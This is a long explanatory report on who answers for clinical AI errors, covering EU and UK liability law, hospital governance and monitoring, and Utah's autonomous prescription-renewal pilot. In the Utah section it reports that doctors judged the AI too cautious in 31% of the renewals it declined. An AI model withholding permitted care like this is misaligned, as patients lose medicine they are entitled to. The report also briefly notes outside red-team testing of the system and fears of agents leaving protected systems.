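- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use.

If the patient has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. In complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is *likely* and proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure. The directive's preamble gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

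### One missed cancer under the old and new rules

Suppose that in 2027 a hospital in an EU country buys software that reads chest scans. The software clears a scan that shows a faint lung tumour, and the radiologist agrees. Eighteen months later the cancer has spread, and the patient sues the developer.

| Question | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the software a product? | Unclear | Yes |
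| Can the patient get the developer's test results? | Depends on national court procedure | Yes, if the claim is plausible and the request proportionate |
| Who proves the defect? | The patient | The patient, unless a presumption applies |
| Who proves that it caused the harm? | The patient | The patient, unless a presumption applies |
| What if an update introduced the defect? | The developer may say the original product was sound | The developer is liable if it controlled the update |
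| When does the right to sue end? | 10 years after the product went into circulation | Usually 10 years, but 25 if the injury was slow to appear |

(Under both directives, a patient also has only three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable.)

The missed tumour doesn't by itself prove a defect, so the patient's lawyer would ask for the test results by type of tumour. Suppose the results show that the software catches 90% of tumours overall but only 55% of faint ones, and the instructions never mentioned this. The patient could argue that hospitals and their patients were entitled to expect better, or at least to be warned.

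If the developer withholds the results after a court order, the court presumes the defect. The court would also presume it if the developer had breached a safety rule, but because of the Omnibus, the patient can rely only on a breach of the Medical Device Regulation, and not of the AI Act's rules on training data, until August 2028. The "obvious malfunction" presumption probably doesn't help the patient when the tumour is faint, though it might if the software had displayed another patient's scan.

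If all this fails, the patient can argue that proof is excessively difficult. The patient wouldn't have to explain how the model works, but would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as a comparison with similar products or a pattern of misses at other hospitals.

The presumption of causation may matter even more. The earlier claim over a false all-clear narrowly failed because there was only a 50% chance that the AI had made the difference. If the court presumes causation instead, the patient wins, because the developer has to prove that the AI made no difference and can't do that when the chance is 50%.

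Countries also set their own standards of proof. German judges normally must be convinced of a fact, which takes more than finding it slightly more likely than not. The next table represents this standard as 90%, although German law doesn't use a number. The table assumes the patient has already proved the defect.

| Chance that the AI made the difference | More likely than not: patient must prove it | More likely than not: developer must disprove it | 90% standard: patient must prove it | 90% standard: developer must disprove it |
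| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Patient loses | Patient loses | Patient loses | Patient wins |
| 50% | Patient loses | Patient wins | Patient loses | Patient wins |
| 80% | Patient wins | Patient wins | Patient loses | Patient wins |

The presumption changes the outcome only in the middle case under the lower standard, but in all three cases under the stricter one. A developer could fairly object to the top row, where it pays for harm that its product probably didn't cause. The patient could reply that the old rule was just as harsh to patients in the bottom row, and that the developer is better placed to test how its product affects radiologists. Developers may respond by running more of those tests, which would be good.

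Under the directive, a developer can't reduce what it owes a patient on the ground that someone else also contributed to the harm. If the alert on the ward was defective and the hospital's threshold helped cause the death, the family could recover the whole sum from the developer, which could then seek a share from the hospital under national law. The family's compensation would not depend on how the two divide the blame.

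Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. Until a country does so, a patient generally can't use the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A patient's rights may therefore depend on whether the country has passed its law, as well as on when the product went on sale.

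### Claims against hospitals and clinicians

The new directive covers manufacturers, so a patient who sues a hospital for using the software badly normally has to prove fault under national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help such patients. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a party's fault had led to the AI's output. In the ward case, if the family had shown that the hospital ignored the alert's instructions when it raised the threshold, the court could have presumed that this was why the program didn't page the nurse.

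The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients may have lost less than it seems, because the preamble excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice, as most assistive AI does. The proposal would probably not have covered a case in which a radiologist read the scan and agreed with the false all-clear.

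National laws can still ease the patient's burden of proof. German law, for instance, presumes that a clinician didn't take an important medical measure if it isn't in the patient's records. But few countries have written rules specifically for AI. *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, a 2025 report from the World Health Organization's European office, draws on a survey answered by 50 of the 53 countries in the office's region, which extends into Central Asia. Only four (8%) had liability standards for AI in health, although 32 already used AI to help with diagnosis. Legal uncertainty was a barrier to adoption for 43 of the 50. Patients in countries without such standards can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but they and their doctors have little idea how a court will apply it to AI.

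Staff may not know the existing rules. Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, surveyed 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and technical staff in one Romanian hospital network. Only 24.8% were familiar with the AI Act, compared with 67.9% for the EU's data protection law. Participants who knew more about liability were more confident about disclosing and reporting AI errors (a correlation of 0.49). The survey can't show that teaching people the law would make them report more, and a single network may not be typical.

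### Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. It sets requirements, publishes guidance and oversees the market, but independent bodies certify higher-risk devices. The governing law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, derives from EU directives that the EU has since replaced. Northern Ireland follows the EU's current device rules. NHS organisations must also meet separate clinical safety standards.

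The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox, or controlled setting, where developers and regulators can try out new products and new ways of checking them. Freyer and colleagues found no product specific to intensive care in its first two phases. Applications for a third phase opened in October 2026. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), its focus is post-market surveillance and the safe management of devices throughout their working lives. That is a good choice, because the deterioration alert's worst problem came from a change the hospital made after buying it.

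In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission on the regulation of healthcare AI. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer a call for evidence aren't a random sample, and dissatisfied people may be more likely to reply. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm's summary, reports that the main complaint was that the framework was designed for devices that don't change, and that respondents wanted significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

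The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) highlights four:

- staged authorisation, in which new models start under close supervision, like learner drivers with L-plates;
- continuous monitoring of devices in real use;
- safety information about each device, including adverse incidents, that the public can search;
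- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

Staged authorisation could have exposed the alert's weakness quickly. Suppose the developer claims the alert catches 80% of deteriorating patients, but the true figure for surgical patients is 40%. Among the first 10 surgical patients to deteriorate, it would catch about four. If the 80% figure were true for these patients, the chance of catching four or fewer would be less than 1%. But staged authorisation would reveal this only if someone looked for missed cases and counted surgical patients separately. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

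The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Accepting them doesn't change the law, and new enforcement powers will probably need legislation.

The remit of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare included liability, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). The Commission's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that members considered unclear liability a significant obstacle to adoption. Yet none of the four highlighted recommendations changes what a patient has to prove in court. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the old EU directive into British law, remains in force, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and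 Wales, began a review of it in 2025. If the same software missed the same tumour in London, the patient would have to prove negligence, or persuade a court that the software was a product and then prove, without the new presumptions, that it was defective and caused the harm.

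## What can a hospital do so that an AI error can be traced and answered for?

A hospital holds much of the evidence about an AI error, regardless of who has to prove fault in court. It also decides who checks the software and who can switch it off. Most of the useful measures are routine administration: keeping a list of AI tools, naming the people responsible for them, testing them, and keeping records. These measures make errors easier to trace, but they take staff time, and research hasn't yet shown that they reduce harm to patients.

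### Listing the tools and naming an owner

A hospital can start by listing every AI tool it uses, including features that came with a scanner or an electronic record system. Staff often fail to connect a harm with the software behind it. If the list shows that a ward had an alert for deteriorating patients, an investigator will know to look up the patient's score.

Some hospitals seem not to have a list of the digital tools they use. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations in England how many digital tools of any kind they used. The answers ranged from 0 to 1,115. Three hospital trusts reported only three tools each, which is hard to believe of any modern hospital. Another 25 organisations gave no figures, saying they didn't hold the information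 or claiming a legal exemption.

Each entry should give the product, supplier, version, purpose and location, along with any settings the hospital controls. For the deterioration alert, that means the threshold and the date of every change to it. The main burden is keeping the entries current, since a supplier can add an AI feature in a routine update.

Each tool also needs a named owner, so that every setting has someone in charge of it. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops guidance with health systems and technology companies, recommend something similar in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025). They ask hospitals to designate someone with technical expertise to lead the use of AI and to keep the hospital's board informed.

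Yang and colleagues also want a named person to have the authority to suspend a tool. If that person had to wait for a monthly committee meeting, an alert could go on missing patients for weeks. Switching off an alert is also risky if nurses have come to rely on it, so the person needs a fallback plan, such as more frequent manual checks. They also need a deputy for nights and weekends.

### Writing down the chain of accountability

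Yang and colleagues propose that hospitals complete "accountability-chain documentation" before they use an AI tool. The document lists who is responsible for building the model, connecting it to other systems, testing it locally, monitoring it, training its users, reviewing incidents and suspending it. It also records when responsibility passes from one party to another, what each party must report, and whom staff should contact if the tool gets worse or harms someone.

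A short version for the deterioration alert might look like this.

| Task | Who is responsible | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build and update the model | Developer's safety lead | Tell the owner 30 days before any update |
| Connect it to records and pagers | Hospital IT lead | Send a test page every morning and report failures to the wards at once |
| Test it locally | Hospital data analyst | Give the owner results for each main patient group before first use and after each update |
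| Set the threshold | Owner (deputy medical director) | Approve a change only after a new local test |
| Train users | Nurse educator | Tell nurses which patients the alert tends to miss |
| Monitor it | Hospital data analyst | Report missed cases to the owner every month |
| Review incidents | Patient safety lead | Send findings to the owner and developer |
| Suspend it | Owner, or the duty manager at night | Move wards to hourly manual observations |

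Yang and colleagues' list doesn't include the row on the threshold, which would have mattered most on the ward. The hospital would also need to put the developer's duties into the contract, because an internal document doesn't bind an outside company.

If the deputy medical director is named as the owner but gets no analyst and no time, the document may only identify who will take the blame. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paperwork can take time away from patients, and that large academic hospitals can handle it more easily than community hospitals. They haven't tested their framework in practice or consulted hospital leaders directly.

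They try to limit the burden by matching the requirements to the tool. For software that drafts clinical notes, they suggest a named lead, training for clinicians and regular reports on how well it performs for different groups of patients. For software that reads scans and sets priorities before a radiologist looks, they also want testing at every site and limits on what it may do alone. Hospitals would suspend it if its performance for any patient group fell below a set level.

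### Testing on local patients

A hospital can test a model on last year's patient records, or run it for a few months without showing staff the results. Either test can show whether the model suits the hospital's own patients, and it gives clinicians an error rate they can use.

Conteh and colleagues describe a COVID-19 model with an AUROC above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 in real hospitals. They also describe a triage system, KATE, that was right for 78.5% of adults but 67.1% of children. A children's hospital that relied on the adult figure would expect about 22 errors per 100 patients but get about 33.

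Three surveys cited by Conteh and colleagues suggest that many American hospitals don't do this testing. In the three surveys, about 53%, 61% and 71% of hospitals checked accuracy, and 49%, 44% and 57%, respectively, checked for bias. The surveys covered different groups of hospitals, and the highest figures come from hospitals that had already adopted machine learning. Conteh and colleagues mistakenly call the 47.4% of hospitals that didn't check accuracy a "majority". A hospital that only read the supplier's report might also have answered that it checked accuracy, so the surveys don't measure how good the testing was.

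Testing takes an analyst, access to records and clinicians' time to confirm which patients had the condition. DEPLOYR, a testing system that Conteh and colleagues describe, showed that a model performed differently in live use than on old records. But it required cloud software, specialist programming and access to a data warehouse, which many hospitals don't have.

### Making a safety case

Test results alone don't show that a tool is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* traces the idea to the nuclear industry and contrasts it with a compliance check, in which people assume a technology is safe because it meets certain technical standards.

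Suppose the hospital claims that, with a threshold of 0.30, the alert is acceptably safe as an addition to four-hourly observations on the surgical ward. The hospital's evidence is that the alert flagged 41 of the 50 surgical patients who deteriorated last year, that every test page reached a nurse, and that nurses did 95% of observations on time.

The claim relies on nurses' observations to catch the patients the alert misses, but nurses who expect a page may start to delay those observations. The hospital can check this by comparing the share of observations done on time before and after it introduces the alert. If the share falls, the claim no longer holds, and the hospital has to fix the problem or withdraw the alert. The sample of 50 patients is also small, so catching 41 of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 69% to 90%.

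The claim includes a specific threshold, so the hospital would need new evidence to raise it to 0.40. In the ward case, the hospital would have had to check how many surgical patients the higher threshold would miss.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) helps developers make this kind of argument about a machine-learning model. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the data stage, the developer of the deterioration alert would have had to argue that its training data represented surgical patients, which would have made the shortage of those patients hard to overlook.

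English health services already have two standards based on safety cases. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own because the risks depend on how it uses the product. Clinical safety officers, who are clinicians trained in digital safety, oversee the work. The manufacturer also keeps a hazard log, which must track each hazard from discovery through assessment, mitigation and monitoring, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*.

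The current versions of the standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must still only "have regard to" them, which means taking them into account, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe them as legal requirements. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers. A consultation on revising the standards closed in September 2026. NHS England's focus groups had identified AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger monitoring after a product goes into use.

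Compliance is poor. In a study of digital tools generally, not just AI, Oskrochi and colleagues found that 17.3% of the tools with compliance data had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented safety case. A tool without a safety case isn't necessarily unsafe, but if it harmed a patient, an investigator might find no record of which risks the hospital had considered.

### Training staff

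Staff need to know where a tool tends to fail, how to override it and how to report an error. In the Romanian survey by Popa and colleagues, 39.4% of participants had witnessed an AI error or near miss, but only 35.8% had received training on AI errors.

Nurses had the lowest average scores for confidence in disclosing an AI error (2.8 out of 5) and for readiness to report one (2.6). Legal and compliance staff had the highest (3.8 and 3.6). This is worrying because nurses are often the first to see that a patient's condition doesn't match the software's output. But the survey included only 27 nurses and 11 legal and compliance staff, so the scores are imprecise.

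People who had witnessed an AI error were more confident about disclosing one, but also more inclined to change their practice to protect themselves legally. A hospital that wants staff to report errors therefore has to tell them how it will treat those who do, as well as where to find the form.

General warnings about automation bias may not help much, judging from Qazi and colleagues' trial. It is probably more useful to tell nurses that this alert misses more surgical patients than medical ones. A one-hour session for 200 nurses takes 200 hours of staff time, and the hospital would need to repeat some of it for new staff and after major updates.

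### Recording outputs and versions

A hospital should keep records that let an investigator reconstruct an AI error. The records should follow a format like MedLog, which Noori and colleagues proposed, and also include the hospital's own settings, such as the threshold that triggers an alert.

These records also help a hospital find other patients affected by the same fault. A coding error in QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, required clinicians to review seven years' worth of patients with incorrect scores, according to Oskrochi and colleagues. If a hospital has logged versions and inputs, it can search for the affected patients and recalculate their scores.

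An alert that scores 400 patients every 15 minutes produces about 14 million scores a year. Each score is a few numbers, so storing them should be manageable. However, the supplier may not want to share the inputs or say when it has changed the model. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals' data agreements cover rights to a model's outputs and local performance data. Hospitals should negotiate these terms before they sign, when they have the most bargaining power. Logs contain sensitive information, so they add to the hospital's privacy and security work.

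### Monitoring for missed cases

One purpose of monitoring is to reveal performance drift. Suppose a sepsis alert caught 90% of cases when the hospital tested it, and the owner wants to know if that falls to 80%. The owner accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed sepsis cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

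The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs about 1,000 patients to get 69 cases.

An alert that still catches 90% would miss about 7 of the 69, and one that catches 80% would miss about 14. The hospital could investigate if it finds 12 or more misses. (Because misses are whole numbers, this rule has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the fall, slightly different from the targets.)

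To count missed cases, the hospital has to check the patients the alert didn't flag. The table below shows the results for 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis, if the alert also wrongly flags 10% of the other 930.

| | Alert catches 90% | Alert catches 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 63 | 56 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 93 | 93 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 40% | 38% |
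| Sepsis cases missed | 7 | 14 |

A team that reviewed only flagged patients would see the share of correct alerts fall from 40% to 38%, which could easily be due to chance. It would not see that the number of missed patients had doubled.

Reading the charts of the roughly 850 unflagged patients would take about 140 hours at ten minutes each. Starting with patients who turned out to have sepsis and checking whether the alert had flagged them is much faster. The hospital can find these patients through blood tests, transfers to intensive care and deaths, and reviewing 70 of their charts takes about 12 hours. This method will still miss patients whose sepsis nobody diagnosed.

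### Why small hospitals struggle

A small hospital needs as many cases as a large one, so it takes much longer to collect them.

| Patients monitored each month | Sepsis cases each month | Time to reach 69 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 70 | 1 month |
| 200 | 14 | 5 months |
| 40 | About 3 | 2 years |

The developer may well replace the model within those two years, and then the hospital has to start counting again. Checking the model on one group of patients takes even longer. If a tenth of sepsis cases are in surgical patients, the middle hospital needs about four years to collect 69 such cases.

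Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the hospital knows the original 90% exactly. If it estimated that rate from its own patients, it would need about 157 cases before the change and 157 after. And if it repeated a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on new patients every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 46%.

Small hospitals could pool their results with others that use the same version of the product. They would detect a general decline in the model much sooner, but pooling could hide a problem in one hospital. Counting alerts and missing inputs every day helps catch local faults. If the connection to the laboratory breaks and alerts drop from 20 a day to 5, somebody can notice within days without having to confirm any sepsis cases.

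The Joint Commission and CHAI also suggest that hospitals can get help with monitoring from their suppliers. That may be the only realistic option for a hospital without an analyst, but the supplier has an interest in finding that its product works. The hospital should at least ask how many cases the product missed and how the supplier looked for them.

Many hospitals do no such monitoring. Conteh and colleagues cite a national survey in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those didn't check continuously for drift.

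### Reviewing incidents

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to treat AI errors and near misses like other patient safety events, using the reporting systems they already have. That avoids the cost of a separate system, but the existing form needs a field for the AI product and its version so that staff can find these reports later.

They also encourage hospitals to share reports voluntarily with an independent organisation that conceals each hospital's identity. The organisation might find the same miss at 20 hospitals when each hospital has seen it only once. Confidentiality should make hospitals more willing to take part, but it won't help with errors that staff never record.

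A report of an AI error is less useful if it doesn't describe where the error happened. It could leave out the hospital's name but still give its size, the kinds of patients it treats, and the software's version and threshold.

A review takes time from clinicians, IT staff and often the developer. In the ward case, reviewers should check the alert's log and the history of its threshold before asking the nurse to explain the midnight decision, because the nurse's part is the easiest to find.

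### Telling patients

Patients who don't know that AI played a part in their care can't ask whether it contributed to an error. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals tell patients, "when appropriate", if AI directly affects their care, and get consent where relevant. That leaves hospitals a lot of discretion, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no settled standard for what to tell patients about AI's role and limits.

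Patients seem to want some of this information. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite a survey in which many respondents wanted to know if a computer had predicted that they would develop a disease. Many also felt they would lack emotional support if a computer gave them the result.

Hospitals could reasonably give patients more information when the AI has more influence on a decision the patient has to make. A leaflet may be enough for an alert that runs in the background on every ward. If software has classed a polyp as harmless and the endoscopist proposes to leave it in place, the patient should hear this in person, along with how often the software is wrong. These conversations lengthen appointments, and some patients may worry about a tool that makes their care safer.

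After an error, the hospital should speak to the patient or family before it has established the cause. It could tell the dead man's family that an alert was running, that it didn't page the nurse, that the hospital had raised the threshold that spring, and that it doesn't yet know whether a page would have saved him. Someone with training should lead this conversation, rather than whichever nurse is on duty. The hospital may fear that openness will encourage a lawsuit, but the family is entitled to an explanation whether or not they have a legal claim.

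### Accreditation and certification

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on its guidance with CHAI, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). CHAI had just published detailed playbooks to help hospitals apply the guidance. The playbooks cover topics including risk assessments, data management and dealing with outside suppliers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

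The certification covers how a hospital manages AI but does not validate any particular product. A certified hospital could still have an alert that misses most of its surgical patients, though the hospital should be more likely to find out. Because the programme is voluntary, it may mainly attract hospitals that already manage AI well.

NHS England's focus groups unanimously wanted to keep clinical safety standards mandatory, and thought voluntary compliance would not be enough. But England's experience suggests that a mandate alone doesn't ensure compliance. Many tools have no safety case, perhaps partly because, as Oskrochi and colleagues point out, no central body monitors compliance with the two NHS standards.

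### Does better governance reduce harm?

A review by Conteh and colleagues identifies four gaps in how hospitals govern AI: monitoring tools after they go into use, protecting patients from tools that perform unequally across groups, making clear who is accountable, and giving hospitals the capacity to govern AI. The review offers good evidence that these gaps exist, but no study it describes shows that better governance reduces harm to patients.

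Some of the studies report better results for patients. In one, deaths in hospital fell from 21.3% to 9.0% with a sepsis algorithm. That is evidence about the algorithm and doesn't show whether the committees or documents around it helped. Another study found that hospitals using AI had improving trends in pneumonia deaths but worsening trends in readmissions, and it couldn't show that AI caused either.

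A list of AI tools, a named owner and a record of versions and settings take relatively little work, and they are worth having even if they only help the hospital find out what happened after an error. Detailed documents for every tool are harder to justify without evidence that they help, especially where the person writing them would otherwise be looking for missed cases.

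## How should responsibility be divided, especially when AI acts alone?

Most hospital safeguards rely on a clinician to review the software's output before it affects the patient, but a few systems already make decisions about individual patients without one. Doctors can't catch errors in cases they never see, so someone else has to answer for those errors. That could be the developer, the organisation that uses the system, or an insurance fund that pays regardless of who is at fault.

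### An eye test that no doctor reads

LumineticsCore screens for diabetic eye disease without an eye specialist reading the images. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance, and El‐Sayed and colleagues think other developers of autonomous systems may need to do the same. They note that the American Medical Association has supported this approach.

Insurance is practical here partly because the task is narrow. Suppose a system like this screens 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have serious eye disease. If it detects 90% of those 500, it misses 50. An insurer can estimate how many of those 50 will lose sight before their next test and set a premium. A specialist can also check the stored images later to see whether the software was wrong.

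But a malpractice policy pays only if the patient can show that the developer is liable. It also wouldn't normally cover a clinic that received a correct result and forgot to refer the patient.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a broader use of autonomous AI in a pilot, announced in January 2026, in which the health technology company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't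 plan to intervene.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed, although the title calls it a draft. A patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor.

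The software may renew about 190 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and heart medicines. It can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists are told that the renewal came from an AI system.

Doctors are meant to withdraw from the process in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
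| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a much weaker safeguard for the second phase than the one in the agreement, with doctors checking only 10% of cases. The pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after its launch, so the AI had not yet renewed any prescriptions on its own. The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year.

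### What the pilot has found

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The 97% is a generous measure. The second review could turn a "no" into a "yes", but the published results describe no review that could do the reverse. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a kidney problem, they might not have known about the problem either. They were the company's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review.

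A second Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, has stricter conditions. Doctors must agree with its AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's pilot agreement includes how often doctors agree with the AI among its benchmarks but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91% rate would fall below Legion's first threshold, though the two pilots may count disagreements differently.

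Doctors also thought Doctronic's AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription, and one of the company's founders said it could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who need their medicine, but it is the same kind of change as raising the threshold on the ward, and the earlier agreement rates wouldn't apply to the adjusted system.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its AI's disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of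 benefits.

A pilot of this size can't reveal much about rare errors. If the AI makes one dangerous renewal in every 1,000, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 won't include any, and a 29% chance that the first 1,250 won't. Checking a sample of later renewals may not help much either. If 10,000 renewals in a month include 10 dangerous ones, a 5% sample has a 60% chance of missing all of them.

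### Critics of the pilot

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued on medical grounds that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

The state refused, and in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That reply addresses the concern about phase 1 but not the one about phase 3. Officials and the board have since set up a joint working group.

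The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued in June that agreement between doctors and the AI doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. Before doctors review fewer cases, the College wants clear lines of responsibility and independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping this work, but the College's point about evidence is still correct.

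### Who answers for a bad renewal in Utah?

Under the agreement, harmed patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against Doctronic. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that Utah's law also allows such agreements to include restitution to users, but this one doesn't include any.

The state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline a doctor over a renewal if the doctor was only its named prescriber and didn't deal directly with the patient. If the pilot leads to claims against the two state bodies, Doctronic must cover them. This moves responsibility from the doctor and the state towards the company, which seems right because the company decides what the software asks and when it refuses.

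The agreement requires Doctronic to have sufficient "financial resources" but doesn't mention insurance. The company has obtained malpractice insurance anyway, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). If a young company has no such insurance, a patient could win a large claim against it and never receive the money.

Doctronic must log every decision point, send the state monthly reports, and report any harmful outcome it learns of. But its agreement with the state exempts the AI from a telehealth rule requiring providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Privacy law still applies and may give patients some access, but it may be easier for the state than for the patient to learn why the software renewed a drug.

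### The dispute over agents

Hospitals and the companies that build the most advanced AI models are now arguing about who should control AI agents and answer for them. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, called this a "standoff" at a conference in October 2026. Anderson said that providers are still liable in most states when an AI tool harms a patient. Health systems are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks, and fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

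Control and liability are hard to negotiate separately. The AI company can change the model and may see the same failure at many hospitals. The hospital decides what an agent may do, such as whether it can order a drug or only suggest one. If the AI company can update the agent whenever it likes while the hospital pays for every mistake, the hospital is paying for the company's decisions. A fairer contract might make the hospital answer for the permissions it grants and the AI company answer for what the agent does, whether or not it stays within them.

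Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability, and he saw Doctronic's insurance as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept some liability. One company's insurance policy is weak evidence of a trend, especially since the company needed a state's permission to operate.

### A harmful renewal

In Utah, Doctronic both builds the software and runs the service. A case with more parties would make the proposals for dividing responsibility easier to compare.

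Suppose a health system buys similar software and lets it renew prescriptions on its own. The software can read blood test results if the customer connects it to the laboratory, but the health system has put this off to save money, and the developer allows customers to delay it. Without the connection, the software only asks patients whether they have had their tests.

A woman of 68 takes spironolactone for heart failure. The drug can raise potassium to a dangerous level in people whose kidneys are failing. She truthfully tells the prescription-renewal software that she had a blood test last week, but nobody has told her that it showed high potassium. The software renews the drug for 90 days under the name of a doctor who never saw the renewal. Two weeks later her heart stops, and she survives with brain damage and losses of $600,000.

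The missing test result is a realistic problem. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the Doctronic pilot should require access to a patient's health record, and compared such access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Under ordinary negligence law, the woman would have to show which party was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury.

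### The AMA's proposal

The AMA published a framework in October 2026 that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the AI's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Under the framework, whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm should be accountable.

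*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants laws that require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If a hospital, insurer or supplier makes doctors use a product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for any resulting harm.

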